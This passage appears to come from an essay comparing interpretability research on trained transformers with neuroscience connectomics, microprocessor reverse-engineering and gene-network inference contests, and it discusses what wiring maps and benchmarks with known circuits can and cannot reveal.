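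*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) went further and looked for meanings in single weights. In a dense model, one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so a description that fits one set of prompts may fail on another. In sparse models, a substantial share of the nonzero weights had an interpretation that passed two separate checks, a far larger share than in dense models. The paper also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable, which makes the overall share look large. The share among nonzero weights is the informative figure, because a zero weight does nothing that needs explaining.

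A sparse model is a different network from the dense models people use, just as syn3.0 is a different organism from the bacterium it came from. It may have learned another way to do the same task, as the Clock and Pizza networks did with addition. To connect the two kinds of model, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" between them. Each bridge is a linear map that converts activity at a layer of one model into activity the other can use. Training requires the combined system to predict text well even when it switches between sparse and dense layers partway through.

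This requirement is much stronger than giving the same answers, because the two models must agree, up to a linear conversion, at every layer with a bridge. They could still compute the next layer's activity differently. A researcher could test for such differences by changing a feature in the sparse model, carrying the change across a bridge, and checking whether the dense model responds as the sparse circuit predicts. Gao and colleagues have early results from tests like this on simple behaviours. If the predictions also hold for changes that the training never covered, the sparse circuit would be a good guide to the dense model for that task, even if its individual weights have no counterparts there.

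## Complete wiring diagrams

Pruning shrinks a network until a person can follow what remains. Neuroscientists have also tried the opposite, mapping every neuron and connection before working out what they do. They call such a map a connectome, and have had one for a worm since 1986 and, more recently, one for the brain of an adult fly.

### Forty years with the worm's map

John White and his colleagues published the first complete map of an animal's synapses, the contacts where one neuron passes a chemical signal to another, in a paper nicknamed "The mind of a worm". *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) describes the mapping of *C. elegans* as part of a larger effort to learn how an animal's genes shape its nervous system and how that system produces behavior. The worm was a good choice because the hermaphrodite has only 302 neurons.

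In 2024, 38 years after the map appeared, Emmons wrote in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* that the circuits behind the worm's behaviour remain incompletely described and that many neurons have no known function. The map still suggests which neurons to test for which roles, and Emmons used newer versions of it to sort the neurons into ten communities that correspond to broad categories of behaviour. But the review *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* concludes that the wiring can't predict how the nervous system as a whole produces behaviour.

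Part of the reason is that the map shows which neurons connect and by how many synapses, but not whether a connection excites or inhibits its target. Even in 2026, Szilagyi and colleagues lacked this information for many of the connections. The number of synapses is also only a rough guide to a connection's strength.

Bargmann and Marder (2013), in *From the connectome to brain function*, named three things that are needed besides the wiring diagram. One is the dynamics of each neuron, since two neurons can respond differently to the same input. Another is neuromodulation, in which chemicals change how neurons and synapses behave, so that one wiring diagram can work as several circuits. They also pointed to parallel circuits, because when two routes lead from an input to an output, the diagram doesn't show which of them matters at a given moment. The vertebrate retina has all three features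 too, so they probably aren't specific to worms and crabs.

Some laboratories now measure directly how neurons affect one another. Simons Foundation (2022) describes experiments, including work by Andrew Leifer's group on the worm, in which researchers activate one neuron and image how the others respond. They can then compare these responses with the anatomy.

### One rhythm from many circuits

Bargmann and Marder's other main example was a small cluster of neurons in crabs and lobsters called the stomatogastric ganglion. Biologists know its wiring, and it produces a simple output called the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire in a fixed order about every 1.5 seconds. A pacemaker group (AB and PD) fires first and inhibits the other two, LP and PY. When the pacemaker stops, both rebound and fire. LP usually receives mostly fast inhibition, which wears off quickly, while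 PY receives mostly slow inhibition, so LP fires before PY.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely an animal has to set the strengths of these connections. They built a model with one cell for each group and seven inhibitory synapses. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths, from zero to 100 nanosiemens, a unit of electrical conductance. The three synapses onto PY could have any of six. They also used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in their electrical properties. They simulated every combination:

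$$5^4 \times 6^3 \times (5 \times 5 \times 6) = 20{,}250{,}000$$

About 4 million of these models, or 20%, fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters. A model passed if 15 features of its rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, all fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' averages. This left 452,516 models, or 2.2% of the total.

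The surviving models varied widely. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of these models. This synapse is also weak in real animals.

Prinz and colleagues then narrowed the target further. They picked three surviving models and looked for others that matched each one within 10% on all 15 features. They found 534 matches for the fast rhythm, 633 for the medium one and 207 for the slow one. Most synapses in these groups still varied over the full range, which is a clear case of degeneracy. Because some synapses had zero strength, two models with the same rhythm could have different wiring diagrams.

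Prinz and colleagues also show the reverse, with five models that have identical connections and strengths but different neurons. One had the right rhythm. In another, LP fired constantly while the other cells stayed silent. The third burst irregularly, the fourth had LP and PY in the wrong order, and in the fifth, PY fired only on every second cycle. A perfect map of this circuit's connections and their strengths would not be enough to predict which of these five behaviors it produces.

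Real lobsters may vary less than the models. Their circuit has to keep working when modulators change its neurons and synapses, which would rule out some of the 452,516 solutions. A synapse that looks unnecessary in the model may also be needed in the lobster to steady neurons that behave chaotically on their own. None of the model neurons behaved that way. But Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, found large variation in animals. They measured three potassium conductances in the same identified neuron from 22 crabs, and each varied by a factor of about three or four.

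Circuits with such differences can seem identical until something perturbs them. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* calls this "cryptic" variability.

### Why an average circuit may not work

When measurements vary between animals, a model built from their averages can fail to reproduce the behavior the animals share. Golowasch and colleagues showed how this can happen, using a model of a single neuron. They made 2,000 versions with random values for five conductances and found 164 that fired exactly one spike in each burst. When they built a neuron with the average conductances of those 164, it fired three spikes per burst.

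This happens because two of the conductances interact. To fire a second spike, the neuron needs enough sodium conductance to produce the spike and enough potassium conductance to reset its voltage after the first. A neuron therefore fires only once if either conductance is low. On a graph with sodium on one axis and potassium on the other, the one-spike neurons form an L along the two axes. Their average can fall between the arms of the L, where both conductances are high enough for several spikes.

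Using the standard deviation as a margin of error didn't help much. Of 500 new models drawn from the region within one standard deviation of the average, only 28% fired a single spike. Measuring sodium in some cells and potassium in others would not have revealed the problem either, since both sets of measurements would tend towards low values. A researcher has to measure both in the same cell to see it. Averaging did work for neurons with two or more spikes per burst.

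Averaging trained networks can fail for a similar reason. Take a network with two hidden units that computes

$$y = v_1\max(0,\, w_1x) + v_2\max(0,\, w_2x)$$

If w₁ and v₁ are 1 and w₂ and v₂ are −1, then y = x for every input. Reversing all four signs swaps the roles of the two units and again gives y = x. But averaging the weights of these two networks makes all four weights zero, so the output is always zero.

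### Fixing the wiring and training the rest

Fly researchers have had more success by treating the map as one constraint among several. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a model of the part of the fruit fly's brain that detects visual motion. It has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, all taken from the map or from repeating a mapped section across the visual field. In simplified notation, the voltage V of neuron i follows

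$$\tau_i\,\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + V_i^{\text{rest}} + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\sigma_{ij}\,N_{ij}\,\max(0, V_j) + \text{input}_i$$

The map gives N, the number of synapses from neuron j. The sign σ is +1 or −1 and comes from data on which genes each cell type uses. The neuron's speed τ, its resting voltage and the strength of a single synapse α are unknown. Neurons of the same type share these values, so the model has only 734 free parameters, compared with well over a million without the map.

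Lappalainen and colleagues set the 734 values using the methods that train artificial networks. The fly model received video clips, and a small second network used the model's activity at a single instant to estimate how each part of the image was moving. Detecting motion requires comparing the current image with earlier ones, so the fly model had to make that comparison itself. The training used no recordings from flies.

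Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models in this way, took the ten that did best on the task, and compared them with recordings from 26 earlier studies. For 32 cell types, biologists knew whether the cell responds more to light turning on or off. The median prediction of the ten models was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells detect moving bright edges, T5 cells detect moving dark edges, and the cells that send them input don't respond selectively to motion. In the model, as in the fly, a T4 cell receives fast excitation from one place and delayed inhibition from a neighbouring place, so its response depends on which place an edge reaches first.

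By removing information, they found out what each source contributed:

- With the full map but random values for the 734 parameters, the models still predicted responses to light and dark well but were poor at predicting motion detection.
- With training but only the connections between cell types, not between individual cells, the predictions were poor.
- With the connections but not the synapse counts, the models could predict which cells detect motion but not which direction they prefer.

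To detect direction, a cell needs lopsided inputs from several places in the visual field, but this local wiring pattern wasn't enough on its own. Lappalainen and colleagues estimated that 19 cell types have such inputs, and the models predicted that only 12 of them detect motion.

This is the strongest case so far that a map can help explain a circuit, but the researchers also relied on decades of earlier biology. That work had shown that the circuit detects motion, so they knew which task to choose. They also knew the answers to most of the questions they tested. The model leaves out electrical synapses and neuromodulation, and it got the response of one important cell type, Tm4, wrong. But some of its predictions are new, and experiments can test them. One is a possible second pathway for motion through cells called TmY3.

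### When a few recordings settle the matter

Even the map and the task together left more than one solution. The 50 models split into three groups according to whether the cell type T4c preferred upward motion, as it does in real flies, preferred downward motion, or had no preference. Their average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the first two groups differed by less than half a per cent. But a single recording from a real T4c cell is enough to choose between the groups. It also settles how two other cell types, Mi4 and Mi9, respond to light, because their preferences were reversed in the models where T4c preferred downward motion.

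Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a theory of when a network built from a wiring diagram can predict neural activity. Beiran described the setup in a talk on the research, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. A "teacher" network stands for the brain, and a "student" network with the same connections learns to reproduce the teacher's activity. The student starts with different values for the properties that a wiring diagram doesn't show. Knowing the connections was often not enough to make the student's activity match the teacher's on a given task. Recordings from a small subset of neurons could remove the ambiguity, and the theory helps researchers choose which neurons to record.

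A chain of two neurons shows how recording one neuron can also determine how another behaves. Suppose the first neuron multiplies its input by g₁ and the second multiplies the result by g₂. If an input of 1 gives an output of 6, g₁ and g₂ could be any pair whose product is 6, such as 2 and 3. Recording the first neuron once gives g₁, and dividing 6 by g₁ gives g₂. This calculation depends on the wiring diagram, which shows that the second neuron gets its input only from the first.

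Some behaviour may need less than this. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) reports that an untrained simulation of the fly nervous system produced behaviour, using a map that includes predictions of each neuron's chemical messenger. In the fly larva, *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) found that the number and weight of each neuron's connections determine the overall response, while the exact wiring determines how inputs are routed. A simulation can therefore get the overall response right even if many of its individual connections are wrong.

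### A compass that theorists described first

Animals keep track of which way they are facing, even in the dark. Theorists had long proposed that a ring of neurons could do this. Each neuron stands for one direction, θ, and the strength of the connection between two neurons depends only on the angle between their directions:

$$w_{ij} = -J_0 + J_1\cos(\theta_i - \theta_j), \qquad J_1 > J_0 > 0$$

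Neurons with similar directions excite each other, and those with opposite directions inhibit each other. With suitable connection strengths, this produces a single "bump" of activity that persists without input. The bump can settle anywhere on the ring because the formula is the same for all directions. When the animal turns, signals about the turn move the bump around the ring. Such a network is called a ring attractor.

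The fruit fly brain has a ring-shaped region called the ellipsoid body, where a bump of activity follows the fly's heading. In 2017, Kim, Rouault and colleagues used light to replace the bump with an artificial one elsewhere on the ring. The circuit kept the new bump and moved it naturally, as a ring attractor should.

At that point, the evidence for the wiring was weak. In *Building a functional connectome of the Drosophila central complex*, Franconville, Beron and Jayaraman (2018) point out that most models of the surrounding region had assumed that two types of neuron connect if they overlap under a light microscope. But neurons can overlap without forming a synapse, so they activated one cell type at a time and recorded from another. They tested 70 pairs of types and found a highly recurrent network with many inputs and few outputs.

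Researchers knew what the circuit was for and had a mechanism in mind before they had the map, so they knew which connections to look for. Someone with only the map would have had to notice that some of the fly's more than 100,000 neurons form a ring, then guess that the ring is a compass.

Seung (2024) made this kind of guess in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*. He used the wiring of the fly's visual system to predict that six cell types detect the orientation of lines and edges. Recordings have yet to confirm these predictions. If they do, the predictions will be better evidence than the compass that a wiring map can reveal function, though Seung too relied on an existing idea of what orientation detectors look like.

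### Motifs in a whole fly brain

The fly's map also allows motif counts on a far larger scale than the worm's. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024) analysed 127,978 neurons and 2.6 million connections in *Network statistics of the whole-brain connectome of Drosophila*, counting only connections with at least five synapses. They used several null models because the dispute over the worm had been about null models that ignore position. The table gives two measures as multiples of their value in the randomised brains. Reciprocity is the share of connections that have a matching connection in the opposite direction, and clustering is how often a neuron's partners connect to each other.

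| What the null model preserves | Reciprocity | Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Overall density of connections | 858 × | 144 × |
| Each neuron's number of connections | 43.8 × | 7.6 × |
| Effect of distance on connection probability | 45.9 × | 10.9 × |
| Number of connections within and between 78 brain regions | 7.2 × | 2.9 × |

The excess of two-way connections varies by a factor of more than a hundred across the four null models, but it appears under all of them. Local wiring alone therefore doesn't explain the excess.

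The evidence on feed-forward loops is less complete. The brain contains about 4 million of them, more than expected, but Lin and colleagues compared three-neuron patterns only with the two null models that ignore position. There are about 14 feed-forward loops for every three-neuron cycle, well above Itzkovitz and Alon's ratio of three to one for undirected local wiring. The three-to-one ratio changes when some neurons have very many connections, as some in the fly do, so this comparison can't replace a proper spatial test.

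The result also depends on where one draws the network's boundary. Three-neuron cycles are more common than expected in the brain as a whole but rarer than expected in most of its 78 regions. Feed-forward loops are overrepresented in most regions, but not in the ellipsoid body, which has one of the highest rates of two-way connections. This pattern fits a ring attractor, in which neurons have to keep each other active. But the three-neuron profile wouldn't identify the compass, because the gnathal ganglia, a region that exchanges signals with the rest of the body, have a similar one, though fewer of their connections run both ways.

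Two groups have drawn opposite conclusions from the fly's wiring. Lin and colleagues took the short paths between neurons as a sign of highly effective communication across the whole brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* modelled how activity would spread and found that small, independent groups of neurons described it best. In this model, stimulating one group had little effect outside it. Deciding between the two conclusions will take experiments that perturb real neurons.

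### What a complete set of weights provides

A trained network's weights and the rules its units follow supply everything the worm's map lacked, and no unmapped chemicals change them. Yet researchers needed a long series of experiments to find how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. Missing biology therefore can't be the whole reason why maps don't produce explanations, though it may explain why the worm's map doesn't predict its behaviour. Even with a perfect simulation of the worm, neuroscientists would still have to work out how it produces that behaviour, which is roughly where interpretability researchers started with trained networks.

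In both fly cases, researchers had a specific idea of what the circuit does. Interpretability researchers know exactly what task a language model was trained on, but knowing that it predicts the next token explains little about any one part. They have made the most progress on narrower tasks, where they could work out possible algorithms in advance. In clock arithmetic, for example, a measurement chosen to distinguish the Clock and Pizza algorithms showed which one a network used. That measurement served the same purpose as the recording from a T4c cell. Recording from a trained network takes little effort, so good hypotheses about what its parts do are scarcer than data.

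The fly researchers also had a reliable list of cell types. Lappalainen and colleagues could merge the four subtypes of T4, and the four of T5, without making the predictions worse. But when they merged all excitatory cells into one type and all inhibitory cells into another, the predictions became about as poor as those with random parameters. Researchers have not yet agreed on such a list for language models.

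A wiring map may be more informative when the wiring is sparse. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this on small artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They gave a second network the same connections as the first, trained it on the same task, and compared the responses of matching neurons. The median correlation was 0.85 when the networks had 10% of the possible connections and 0.38 when they had 80%. Adding noisy estimates of the connection strengths raised the median correlation above 0.9 at every density.

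So a sparse wiring diagram seems to allow fewer ways of doing a task, which is another reason to study weight-sparse transformers. These digit networks were small, though, and similar activity doesn't mean a person can understand it. A useful next experiment would be to keep the wiring of a sparse transformer, retrain its weights from several random starting points, and check whether the same circuits form again.

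## Tests on systems whose workings are known

Researchers can't check an explanation of a cell or a language model against a known right answer, so one that fits the data can be wrong for years before anyone notices. They can test how far to trust a method by trying it on a system they already understand. Neuroscientists have done this with a computer chip and systems biologists with simulated gene networks. Interpretability researchers now build transformers with known circuits for the same reason.

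The idea owes much to *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), an essay by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik. He imagined biologists shooting metal particles at many identical radios and recording which damaged parts went with which faults. For Lazebnik, understanding a radio meant being able to fix a broken one, and he doubted that such a catalogue would enable anyone to do that.

### A chip as a laboratory animal

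In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran a more ambitious version of this experiment on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Other engineers had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors well enough to simulate the voltage on every wire. Jonas told Science News, in *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, that "unlike anything in biology, we understand it on every level".

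Computer science students learn that such a processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two numbers from its registers (small internal stores) to an adder and saving the result. Jonas and Kording tested whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead towards this description. They used three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". The simulation started each game and ran it for ten seconds without a player.

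Jonas and Kording began by disabling a simulated microprocessor's transistors one at a time, forcing each one permanently on, and checking whether three video games still drew their first frame. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, while 1,560 transistors each stopped all three games and 200 stopped two. The remaining 186 each stopped only one game, so a neuroscientist might be tempted to conclude that some of them are specific to Donkey Kong.

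The chip's transistors do small, general jobs, such as adding two binary digits, and no part of the chip is specialised for Donkey Kong. Suppose one transistor helps carry a 1 from one column of a sum to the next. If only Donkey Kong needs that carry while starting up, only Donkey Kong fails without that transistor. A different program that needs the same carry would fail too, and the transistor would no longer look specific to one game.

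The result also depends on how the transistors were disabled, much as the result of an ablation depends on the replacement value. Forcing a transistor on changes nothing if it was already on throughout the start-up. Some of the 1,565 transistors that seemed unnecessary may therefore crash every game if forced off.

The other analyses also found patterns that were real but easy to misread:

- **Tuning curves.** Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a "spike", like the firing of a neuron, and compared the spike rate with the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness. None of the five examples they show is directly involved in setting it. The chip probably does different work at different stages of a game, and the stages also differ in brightness.
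- **Regional averages.** Activity averaged over parts of the chip had rhythms that looked a lot like brain signals. In a brain, some neuroscientists would take these as a clue to how regions communicate. In the chip, they are by-products of the computation.
- **Granger causality.** This method infers that X influences Y if X's past helps predict Y beyond what Y's own past predicts. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps results. It missed the influence in the other direction during Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.
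- **Dimensionality reduction.** Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components. Some followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But they recognised these by comparing the components with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and they had picked six components because that number gave the most interpretable results.

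An algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their wiring arguably came closest to explaining how the chip works. When it was applied to the transistors around three registers, it put those that store information in one group, and two other groups consisted mostly of inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and vice versa. The transistors are all physically the same, so these "types" reflect their positions in the circuit. Someone with only these groups would still be far from discovering that the chip fetches and decodes instructions.

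### Would better experiments have worked?

Jonas and Kording agree that a processor differs greatly from a brain. A small team designed the chip in a few years, its transistors have only three terminals each, and it does far less in parallel. But they see little reason why the methods should give more meaningful results on a brain. They are right to put the burden of proof on those who defend the methods. Still, the failures on the chip show only that the methods can mislead, not how often they do so in animals.

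At least one of the failures applies directly to trained networks. A processor uses the same adder in every program, and a language model uses the same induction heads in many tasks, including continuing repeated text and picking the right name to complete a sentence. If a researcher tests three tasks and finds a head that only one of them needs, the head may still do a general job that the other two didn't require.

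Jonas and Kording acknowledge another objection, that starting a video game is a poor experiment because it involves too many computations at once. If they had made the chip repeat a single operation, the lesions would have been more informative, and if they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one. They omitted such controls because neuroscientists can rarely isolate a single computation in a brain.

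In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster proposes working from the bottom up. A researcher would vary the voltages on a single transistor to learn what it does, then stimulate a handful together to discover AND and OR gates, then move on to adders. Combined with the wiring map, this might lead to a description that an electrical engineer would accept. The method should work on a chip if the researcher tests the right groups. But there are about 3 × 10⁵² ways to choose 20 of the 3,510 transistors, so the researcher would need the wiring map or a good guess to narrow the search. Benster admits that for a brain, nobody knows what the modules are or whether they form a tidy hierarchy.

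Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, used the same chip to test whether a program could learn to recognise causes. They disturbed transistors at 320 points in the simulation and recorded which others changed almost immediately. They then trained a transformer to predict these influences from undisturbed recordings of two transistors at a time. They trained it on half of the chip's transistors, with the chip running Donkey Kong, and tested it on the other half.

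The table gives the average precision of each method's ranking of transistor pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score roughly 0.01 because only about 1% of pairs were causally linked.

| Game | Correlation | Granger causality | Trained transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donkey Kong | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| Pitfall | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Space Invaders | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.49 |

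Plain correlation scored 0.87 for Donkey Kong on a more forgiving measure, the chance that a real link ranks above a randomly chosen non-link. When links are rare, a method can score well on this measure even if most of the links it reports are false. Suppose there are 300 links among 36,000 pairs, and a method finds 270 of them but also flags 5% of the non-links. It then reports 1,785 false links along with the 270 real ones, so only 13% of its findings are correct. The same problem arises when researchers search a large model for a small circuit.

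The study also shows that "known" answers should be treated with some care, because the wiring list didn't give the direction of influence. Wang and Kording had to define the truth by disturbing transistors, and the results differed over time. One transistor affected many others at one moment but only a few, or hardly any, at two other moments. The method also needs many examples of known causes to learn from, which are hard to get for a brain. Even a perfect list of which transistors influence which would not by itself explain how the chip adds.

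### Contests with withheld answers

Systems biologists turned this kind of test into a regular competition called DREAM (Dialogue on Reverse Engineering Assessment and Methods). In its network contests, the organisers hand out measurements of gene activity and keep the network secret. Each team submits a list of possible regulatory links, ranked by confidence, and the organisers score it against the real network.

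Nobody knows the complete gene network of a living cell. The organisers of the third contest explain in *Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models* that they sometimes have to simulate the data, which is less realistic but lets them know the correct answer. They took pieces of the known networks of *E. coli* and yeast and used equations to generate the activity of each gene. The teams didn't know those equations and had to make simplifying assumptions, for example that effects are linear (Marbach et al., 2010). Biologists studying real cells don't know the equations either, and the real ones are more complicated.

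However, a method can do well on a simulation because of the simulation's quirks. In the contest on networks of 100 genes, the winning method had an average precision of 0.58 across the five networks, compared with 0.20 for the runner-up. According to *ENNET*, which describes a competing method, researchers came to believe that the winner relied on an assumption about measurement noise that happened to hold in that simulation. The organisers later changed the noise, and the same method came seventh in the next contest.

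Marbach and colleagues compared 29 methods from the third contest and looked at where in the network each made its mistakes. Three errors were systematic:

| Real wiring | Typical mistake | What the inferred map shows |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: X → Y → Z | Adds X → Z | A false feed-forward loop |
| Fan-out: X → Y and X → Z | Adds a link between Y and Z | A false feed-forward loop |
| Fan-in: X → Z and Y → Z | Misses one of the links | A gene with too few regulators |

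Two of the three errors create the pattern that made motifs famous, so anyone who counts motifs in an inferred network may be counting the inference method's mistakes. This criticism doesn't apply in the same way to Alon's map of *E. coli*, which came from laboratory experiments on individual links. Marbach et al. acknowledge that the error analysis also has a weakness, because motifs overlap and a missed link may belong to both a chain and a fan-in.

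The first mistake, called a cascade error, is easy to reproduce. In a linear chain with independent noise, the correlation between the two ends is the product of the correlations along the way:

$$r_{XZ} = r_{XY}\; r_{YZ}$$

If the two real links that indirectly connect X and Z each have a correlation of 0.9, X and Z have a correlation of 0.81 with no direct link between them. A real link elsewhere in the network with a correlation of 0.6 would rank below this false one. *Multiple Linear Regression for Reconstruction of Gene Regulatory Networks* reports that several studies have found such indirect effects to be the main source of false links.

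One way to remove the false link is to check whether X still helps predict Z once Y is known. In the chain it doesn't, so the false link disappears. In a real feed-forward loop, X may help only a little, because X and Y tend to rise and fall together, and a strict test will then remove a real link. In the fifth contest, methods based on simple correlation recovered feed-forward loops more reliably, while methods that checked for redundant links did better on chains.

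Deleting genes doesn't avoid these problems. *Ensemble Inference and Inferability of Gene Regulatory Networks* simulated deleting each gene in networks from the fourth contest. When a deletion failed to reveal an influence it should have, 90% of the failures involved a gene with several regulators, because the remaining regulators could make up for the missing one, the same redundancy that hides backups in yeast.

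### What combining methods can and cannot do

Averaging the rankings from several methods can give a more accurate ranking than any one of them, because different methods make different mistakes. Suppose one method ranks a real link fifth and a false link first, while another ranks the real link eighth and the false link fortieth. The real link's average rank is 6.5 and the false link's is 20.5, so the real link comes out ahead even though the first method ranked it lower.

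*Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference* (Marbach et al., 2012) combined the predictions of 35 methods from the fifth contest. No single method was best on every data set, but the combined predictions did well on all of them. The combined networks for *E. coli* and another bacterium, *Staphylococcus aureus*, each had about 1,700 links, and the researchers expected about half of these to be correct. They then tested 53 newly predicted *E. coli* links in the laboratory and found support for 23. Those 23 would have counted as errors when scored against a database that didn't yet contain them, so an incomplete database can make a method look less accurate than it is.

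Averaging can't remove an error that every method makes. *Assessment of Network Inference Methods* looked at the links that every entry in an earlier 100-gene contest had missed. Depending on the network, between 56% and 86% of these were links that no method could have inferred from the available data. To find them, the teams needed different experiments rather than more methods.

Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *Wisdom of crowds in network inference* (2012) reports that methods in the fifth contest did well on the simulated network and on *E. coli* but poorly on yeast, whose cells are more complicated than a bacterium's.

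### False loops in trained networks

Cascade errors can appear in a transformer even when the data have no noise, if a researcher draws edges from total effects instead of direct effects. Total effects include influences that pass through other components.

Suppose raising X by 1 raises Y by 0.8, and raising Y by 1 raises Z by 0.5, with no direct connection from X to Z. If a researcher raises X by 1 and lets the rest of the model respond, Z rises by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the researcher draws an edge for every effect clearly above zero, the graph will include an edge from X to Z, and the chain will look like a feed-forward loop.

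Longer chains make this much worse. A chain of ten features has nine direct edges and no feed-forward loops. In the graph of total effects, every feature has an edge to every later one, which makes 45 edges and 120 feed-forward loops. All of these loops are coherent, whatever the signs of the direct edges, because each total effect is the product of the direct effects between the two features. A researcher who knew Alon's work might well mistake this for a similarity to the *E. coli* network.

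For a linear network without cycles, the relation is exact. If the matrix B contains all the direct effects, the total effects are

$$T = B + B^2 + B^3 + \dots = (I - B)^{-1} - I$$

where I is the identity matrix, B² adds up all the two-step paths, B³ the three-step paths, and so on. Someone who has measured every total effect can therefore recover the direct ones:

$$B = I - (I + T)^{-1}$$

Total effects can also hide a real loop. If X in the example has a direct effect of −0.4 on Z, it exactly cancels the effect through Y. The total effect of X on Z is then zero, so the graph shows only a chain.

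Transformers aren't linear, so the formula is only a guide, but researchers have a better option that geneticists rarely have. They can change X, hold every component in between at its original value, and see whether Z still responds. Wang and Kording could only approximate this test on the chip, by looking at the first instants after a disturbance, before most indirect effects had time to spread. Path patching runs the test without that approximation. ACDC and edge attribution patching work on the direct connections in the model's computation graph, and attribution graphs also use direct effects.

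The danger of false loops is greatest in graphs built from ordinary ablations or activation patching, such as the graphs of attention heads that *A Path Already Walked* recommends. If the heads in between can respond to an intervention, such a graph will be full of false loops. Even a direct effect has to be reported with the conditions under which it was measured. If Z needs both X and Y, X will have no direct effect on Z while Y is held at zero and a large one while Y is held high.

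### Transformers built from known programs

Interpretability researchers can go further than the DREAM organisers by choosing the mechanism themselves. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program written in the language RASP into the weights of a working transformer. Each RASP operation corresponds to something an attention head or an MLP can do.

One example is a program that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. An MLP can write 1 at every x and 0 everywhere else, and an attention head can then average these values by attending equally to all positions so far. For the text "a x x b", the result at the last token is 2/4. The program's author knows exactly which two components compute the result, so researchers can check a circuit-finding method's answer against the correct one.

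*Tracr* suggests several uses for compiled models, including as test cases for interpretability tools. Researchers could also replace part of a trained model with a compiled component to check whether they have understood that part, which is close to Lazebnik's idea of fixing the radio. Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on two compiled models and found that it could recover their circuits completely.

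Compiled models are an easy test, however. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable in the program gets its own directions in the residual stream, so there is no superposition to untangle. The paper acknowledges its limited realism and says that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues tried to make the test harder in *InterpBench* (2024), a collection of transformers that are trained but still have known circuits. They assigned each variable in a program to particular components of an ordinary transformer. During training, they repeatedly copied the activity of one of these components from one input to another and rewarded the network for giving the answer the program would give if the matching variable were swapped in the same way. They also swapped the activity of components outside the circuit and penalised any change in the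 output.

InterpBench trains transformers to implement known circuits, so their weights look more like those of a normally trained network than compiled weights do. The collection includes a simplified version of the indirect object identification task. Because the true edges are known, a researcher can count the edges a method correctly finds and those it wrongly includes, instead of relying on faithfulness. ACDC did well on these models. Ordinary edge attribution patching did worse, but averaging the gradients over several points, as EAP-IG does, made it competitive.

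Mueller, Geiger and colleagues included both known and unknown circuits in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark with two tracks. One track tests methods for finding circuits on four tasks, including arithmetic and choosing names, in models as large as the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. An InterpBench model lets researchers check results against known edges. The correct circuits in the ordinary models are unknown, so the benchmark measures faithfulness for circuits of many sizes. One score measures how well the circuits perform. Another measures how closely they match the full model, which prevents a circuit from getting a perfect score by outperforming that model.

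The best circuit-finding methods either used gradients, as EAP-IG does, or trained a mask over the graph to learn which edges to keep. In the other track, methods have to find where a model stores a particular variable. A supervised search for directions, the method Makelov and colleagues had criticised, did best there. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons, which is disappointing given how much work has gone into them.

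A contest based on MIB followed at the BlackboxNLP workshop later in 2025. Several teams improved on the earlier circuit results, partly by combining the scores of different methods, as Marbach and colleagues had done with gene networks. The same limit should apply here. If all the methods miss a backup head because they rely on the same kind of ablation, averaging their scores won't reveal it.

### Why a built-in answer may be easier to find

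InterpBench trains components outside the circuit to have no effect, so its models should lack backup heads, which are one of the main difficulties of real circuits. In GPT-2 small, for example, other heads take over when the name movers are removed. A method could therefore do well on every model in the collection and still fail on a network with backups.

Using an answer key also means assuming that there is one right circuit, but Méloux and colleagues found several in each of their small networks. If a method returns a circuit that differs from the key but works just as well, the benchmark will count it as wrong, and the researcher has to look at the circuit to find out whether the problem is in the method or the key.

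These tests are therefore more useful for ruling out bad methods than for confirming that a method works. A method that can't find a two-component circuit in a compiled model is unlikely to find circuits in Llama, but a method that passes this test may still do as poorly on a language model as the DREAM methods did on yeast.

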